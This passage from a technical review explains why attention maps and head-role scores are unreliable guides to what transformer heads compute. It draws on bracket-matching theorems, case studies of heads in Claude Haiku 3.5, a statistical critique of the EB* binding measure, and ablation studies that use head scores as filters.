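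The main theorem concerns two-layer models whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. A matched pair such as "[]" has no bearing on which bracket can close next, so its two contributions to the second layer's attention output must cancel:

exp(s_open) · v_open + exp(s_close) · v_close = 0

Here, s is the attention score that a closing bracket gives to each member of the pair, and v is the member's value vector after centring. To prove that this condition is necessary, Wen and colleagues repeatedly insert the same matched pair. If each pair leaves a remainder, the total grows until it outweighs the unmatched bracket, and the model can no longer determine which type to close.

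This condition constrains attention very little. It fixes the ratio of the weights on the two brackets in a pair, but not how the head divides its attention among different pairs. For example, if the two value vectors are equal and opposite, the brackets need equal weights, and if the closing bracket's vector is twice as long, the opening bracket needs twice the weight.

A model can solve the bracket task even with uniform attention. Suppose each combination of bracket type and depth has its own direction, and an opening bracket adds a vector in that direction while the matching closing bracket subtracts it. In "([]", the square brackets cancel and only "(" remains, so the feed-forward part can compute the answer. This head has the maximum possible entropy and no preference for any position, yet the model solves the task for strings of any length. Wen and colleagues trained models with attention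 fixed to be uniform, and these models reached more than 99% accuracy.

The proof that balance is sufficient needs a six-layer feed-forward part, which is deeper than usual. The necessary condition also has a version for models that are only nearly optimal, but its requirements are extreme. With two bracket types, a maximum depth of four and even odds of opening or closing, the shortest strings it covers have 33 brackets, and the permitted error is below 10⁻³⁹. It therefore has little bearing on models that are merely accurate.

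Another theorem shows that two transformers that compute different functions can both be approximated by pruning the same large random network, and that the pruning can leave any one chosen weight matrix identical in both pruned networks. A measure taken from a single weight matrix therefore cannot, in general, identify what a model computes. The theorem does not show that training produces such pairs of networks.

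Wen and colleagues trained small two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy at choosing the closing bracket, but most of their attention maps did not show the intuitive pattern. Across 40 seeds, the average squared difference between two models' maps on a 16-bracket string was 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random maps.

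These differences are less striking than they seem. Two heads that put all their weight on different tokens differ by 2 in each row, or by about 30 on this string. The random maps must therefore spread their attention widely, and the trained maps may be similar partly because they are diffuse. Shuffling the weights in the trained maps would give a better baseline. When the first layer was restricted as the main theorem assumes, the difference between seeds fell to 0.24, so training does not necessarily use all the freedom that the theorem allows. The maps still changed with the learning rate and the bracket encoding.

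A measure based on the theorem did predict behaviour. Among models with the restricted first layer, those with larger violations of the balance condition tended to do worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Extra training that reduced the violations also improved accuracy on these strings. Unlike entropy, this measure combines attention with value vectors, and someone must know what the task requires to calculate it.

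The theorems extend to larger models in the sense that more heads and layers only add possible solutions, so a readable attention map is never guaranteed. Results on bracket sequences can't show how often language models learn unreadable maps. Wen and colleagues do not rule out readable heads, and some heads in language models do track grammar well. But a readable map can also mislead. One model that Wen and colleagues trained to copy its input had a head that attended only to closing brackets. That pattern cannot explain how the model copied opening brackets, which could pass through the residual stream.

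### Three heads on ordinary text

Case studies published by Anthropic in May 2026 show how a plausible label for a head can fail in a production language model. Luger and colleagues examined heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 on a broad range of text. They used a tool that displays attention maps and breaks down attention scores into features, which are directions in the model's activations that represent recognisable concepts.

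One attention head handles line widths, years and split words. Its queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each behaviour, so it seems to have three unrelated functions. Even a correct list of these functions did not fully predict its attention. The tokeniser splits all years from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, but the head attends strongly only for years up to 1986.

A single score would have hidden the head's three jobs. A score for attention between line breaks would capture the known job but miss the other two, which involve years and split words. A previous-token score would combine those two, since in both cases the head often attends one token back. That score would probably still be low. If these cases make up 3% of tokens and the head attends to a sink elsewhere, the score is 0.03, about half what a head that attends evenly scores on a 64-token text.

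Another head's label was too narrow. Earlier work had found that the head selects the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in general text were multiple-choice questions. Instead, it attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat, for example in a dialogue between two speakers. Luger and colleagues think the head has one general job, because its key matrix maps different kinds of "relevant content" features to similar vectors. They are not certain, since they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

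A high score on multiple-choice questions would have described this head accurately but would not have revealed its wider role. An average over ordinary text might have missed the head, because such questions are rare there. The two heads also show why counting a head's behaviours is hard to automate. Both respond to several kinds of text, but one seems to do unrelated things, while the other seems to do the same thing in different settings.

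In the third case, the head that picks out places that do not belong together attended from "Ivory" to "a" in a text about Zambia. An earlier head had brought the information about Zambia to "a" by attending from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. A role score based on tokens misses this. Value-weighted attention also misses it, because it corrects for how much a head reads from a token, not for where the information at that token came from. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, developed methods for finding features that one part of a model writes and that determine where a later head attends.

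Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" nearly eliminated this attention, but substituting each of the 51 other African countries still gave a median weight of 0.27. This supports the idea that the head responds to a mismatch, although the original example's weight of 0.87 was unusually high. Luger and colleagues also found many examples for this head that did not fit the explanation. Their tests show what influences the head's attention, but not how much the model's answers depend on that attention.

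These are a few selected heads, but mixtures seem to be common. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* sorts attention into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an induction target. For the median head, the largest operation accounts for less than a quarter of the attention outside sinks. This figure somewhat exaggerates the mixing, because several operations are ranges of distance. The attention of a head that always links verbs to their objects, for example, would be split across several ranges.

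### Attention binding and accuracy

Tran's *Attention-Head Binding as a Term-Conditioned Mechanistic Marker of Accessibility Concept Emergence* tests whether a head measure tracks a model's knowledge. The measure, EB*, rates how strongly heads link the tokens of a technical term such as "screen reader" or "alt text". Tran applied it to seven models, using 41 terms and 205 prompts about making technology accessible to disabled people. Real terms scored 0.74 and nonsense terms 0.26, so EB* measures more than whether tokens are adjacent.

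EB* had a rank correlation with accuracy of +0.57 early in training and −0.20 later. Removing the binding heads lowered accuracy by 16.7 percentage points in a model with 160 million parameters and raised it by 33.3 points in one with 2.8 billion. Tran concludes that the small model depends on these heads and that the large one no longer does.

The early correlation is fairly strong, but the later one is weak. Squaring them suggests that EB* shares about 32% of the variation in accuracy ranks early on and 4% later. The 205 prompts are not independent, because they use only 41 terms. If each term counts as one observation, an approximate 95% interval is 0.32 to 0.75 for the early correlation and −0.48 to 0.11 for the later one. The data would then support the claim that the relationship weakened, but not that it reversed.

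The relationship might weaken for simple reasons. Both EB* and accuracy rise during training, so if the early figure pools several checkpoints, they would correlate even if neither affected the other. Later, EB* may have little room left to vary. In an earlier version of the study, *Attention-Head Binding as a Mechanistic Marker of Accessibility Concept Emergence* (Tran, 2026), EB* in a one-billion-parameter model levelled off by step 15,000, while accuracy kept improving until step 143,000.

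The ablation results may rest on very few prompts. The code for the earlier version describes a pilot set of 12 prompts and lists the same changes of −16.7 and +33.3 points. On 12 prompts, these changes would amount to two and four answers. If every changed answer moved in the same direction, a two-sided sign test gives p-values of 0.50 and 0.125. The later version mentions nine pilot terms. With two prompts per term, or 18 in total, the changes would amount to three and six answers, with p-values of 0.25 and 0.03. Repeating the ablation on all 205 prompts would remove much of this doubt.

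The small model may also have had little knowledge to lose. Salas, whose work Tran extends, found that models in the same family first showed knowledge of "screen reader" and "alt text" in their answers at about 2.8 billion parameters. But Salas found that models prefer correct definitions before they can produce them, so a recognition test might detect some knowledge at 160 million parameters.

Removing heads can raise accuracy even if those heads were not interfering with the relevant knowledge. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) gives an example from a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Removing previous-token heads from OLMoE, a model with a billion active parameters, raised its accuracy of 58.6% by 26 points. But the intact model already scored the correct name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts. Most of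 its errors came from ranking function words or punctuation above both names, so nearly all the gain must have come from lowering the scores of those other tokens. A similar effect could explain the gain in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

A head's effect can also depend on which other heads are present, as Nam found for the Llama 3 models in *Causal Head Gating*. A head that helps in one model might therefore interfere in another with different surrounding heads, without any general change in its function.

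The training seed could also explain the reversal between the small model and the large one. Tran tested five copies of GPT-2-small trained from different seeds. In four, the binding heads supported the task, and in the fifth they seemed to suppress it. If the heads suppress the task in one run in five, whatever the model's size, two randomly chosen runs would differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). A reversal between one small model and one large model is therefore weak evidence that size was the cause. The estimate of one in five is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 72%. The ten available runs of Pythia-160M would allow a much better test at the smaller size.

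EB* might still help find knowledge that a simple test misses. At one checkpoint with high EB* and middling accuracy, adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy by 61 percentage points, from about 33% to 94%. Most of the other models gained 18 to 37 points. A model that starts with a low score has more room to improve, so showing that EB* predicts these gains would require comparing checkpoints with the same initial accuracy but different EB*.

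### Measures as filters

Head measures are much more useful for choosing what to test. Pythia 1B has 128 heads, which can form about 265 million sets of five. Nobody can ablate every set, but researchers can use a role score to pick a few candidates after running the model once on some prompts. Luger and colleagues use scores this way because the heads with extreme values are often the ones that perform a recognisable function.

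*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) turns this into a procedure. It uses a general signal that takes little compute to find heads that may be specialised, selects those whose attention fits a role, and ablates them as a group. It also ablates the same number of random heads from the same layers for comparison. The procedure screens every head for the role in question instead of giving each head only its best-fitting label, because in models where at least 70% of heads look like sink heads, the sink label would hide many heads that also do something else.

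Xu applied the procedure to four tasks in three models with about a billion active parameters each. The table shows the results for completing a sentence with the correct name. Each figure is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing the top five heads. The brackets give the mean and standard deviation for ten random sets.

| Heads selected by their attention to | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
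|---|---|---|---|
| The correct name | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| The wrong name | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

Heads with the same attention pattern mattered in one model but not in another. In Pythia 1B, the heads that attend to the correct name looked ideal for the task, but removing them did no harm. Removing them produced a small gain, but it was only about one standard deviation above the random average, so it is not good evidence that these heads interfere. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the wrong name hardly changed accuracy but reduced the average gap between the two names' scores from 3.95 to 0.95, so whether the filter succeeded there depends on whether it is judged by accuracy or by the score gap.

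Ablating each group of heads separately can also be misleading. In Pythia 1B, removing the first group in the table did not lower accuracy, removing the second lowered it by 33 points, and removing both lowered it by 53. The first group, which attends to the correct name, therefore seems to act as a backup that matters when the second is missing.

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) found a similar contrast between two types of heads, both selected using a 30% threshold on a measure of information flow. Switching off one type made the correct word significantly less predictable than in the controls, but switching off the other did not. The threshold identified both types as reasonable candidates, but only the intervention showed which type had this effect.

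Once an intervention has confirmed that a group of heads matters, researchers can use the heads' scores to monitor the same model on similar text. For example, they could find prompts on which the heads are unusually inactive and check whether the model makes more errors there. But the confirmation may not hold after further training. In the Pythia-160M run that He and colleagues followed, the number of heads needed to carry the answer kept changing while accuracy stayed high, so anyone tracking a score during training should repeat the intervention at several checkpoints.
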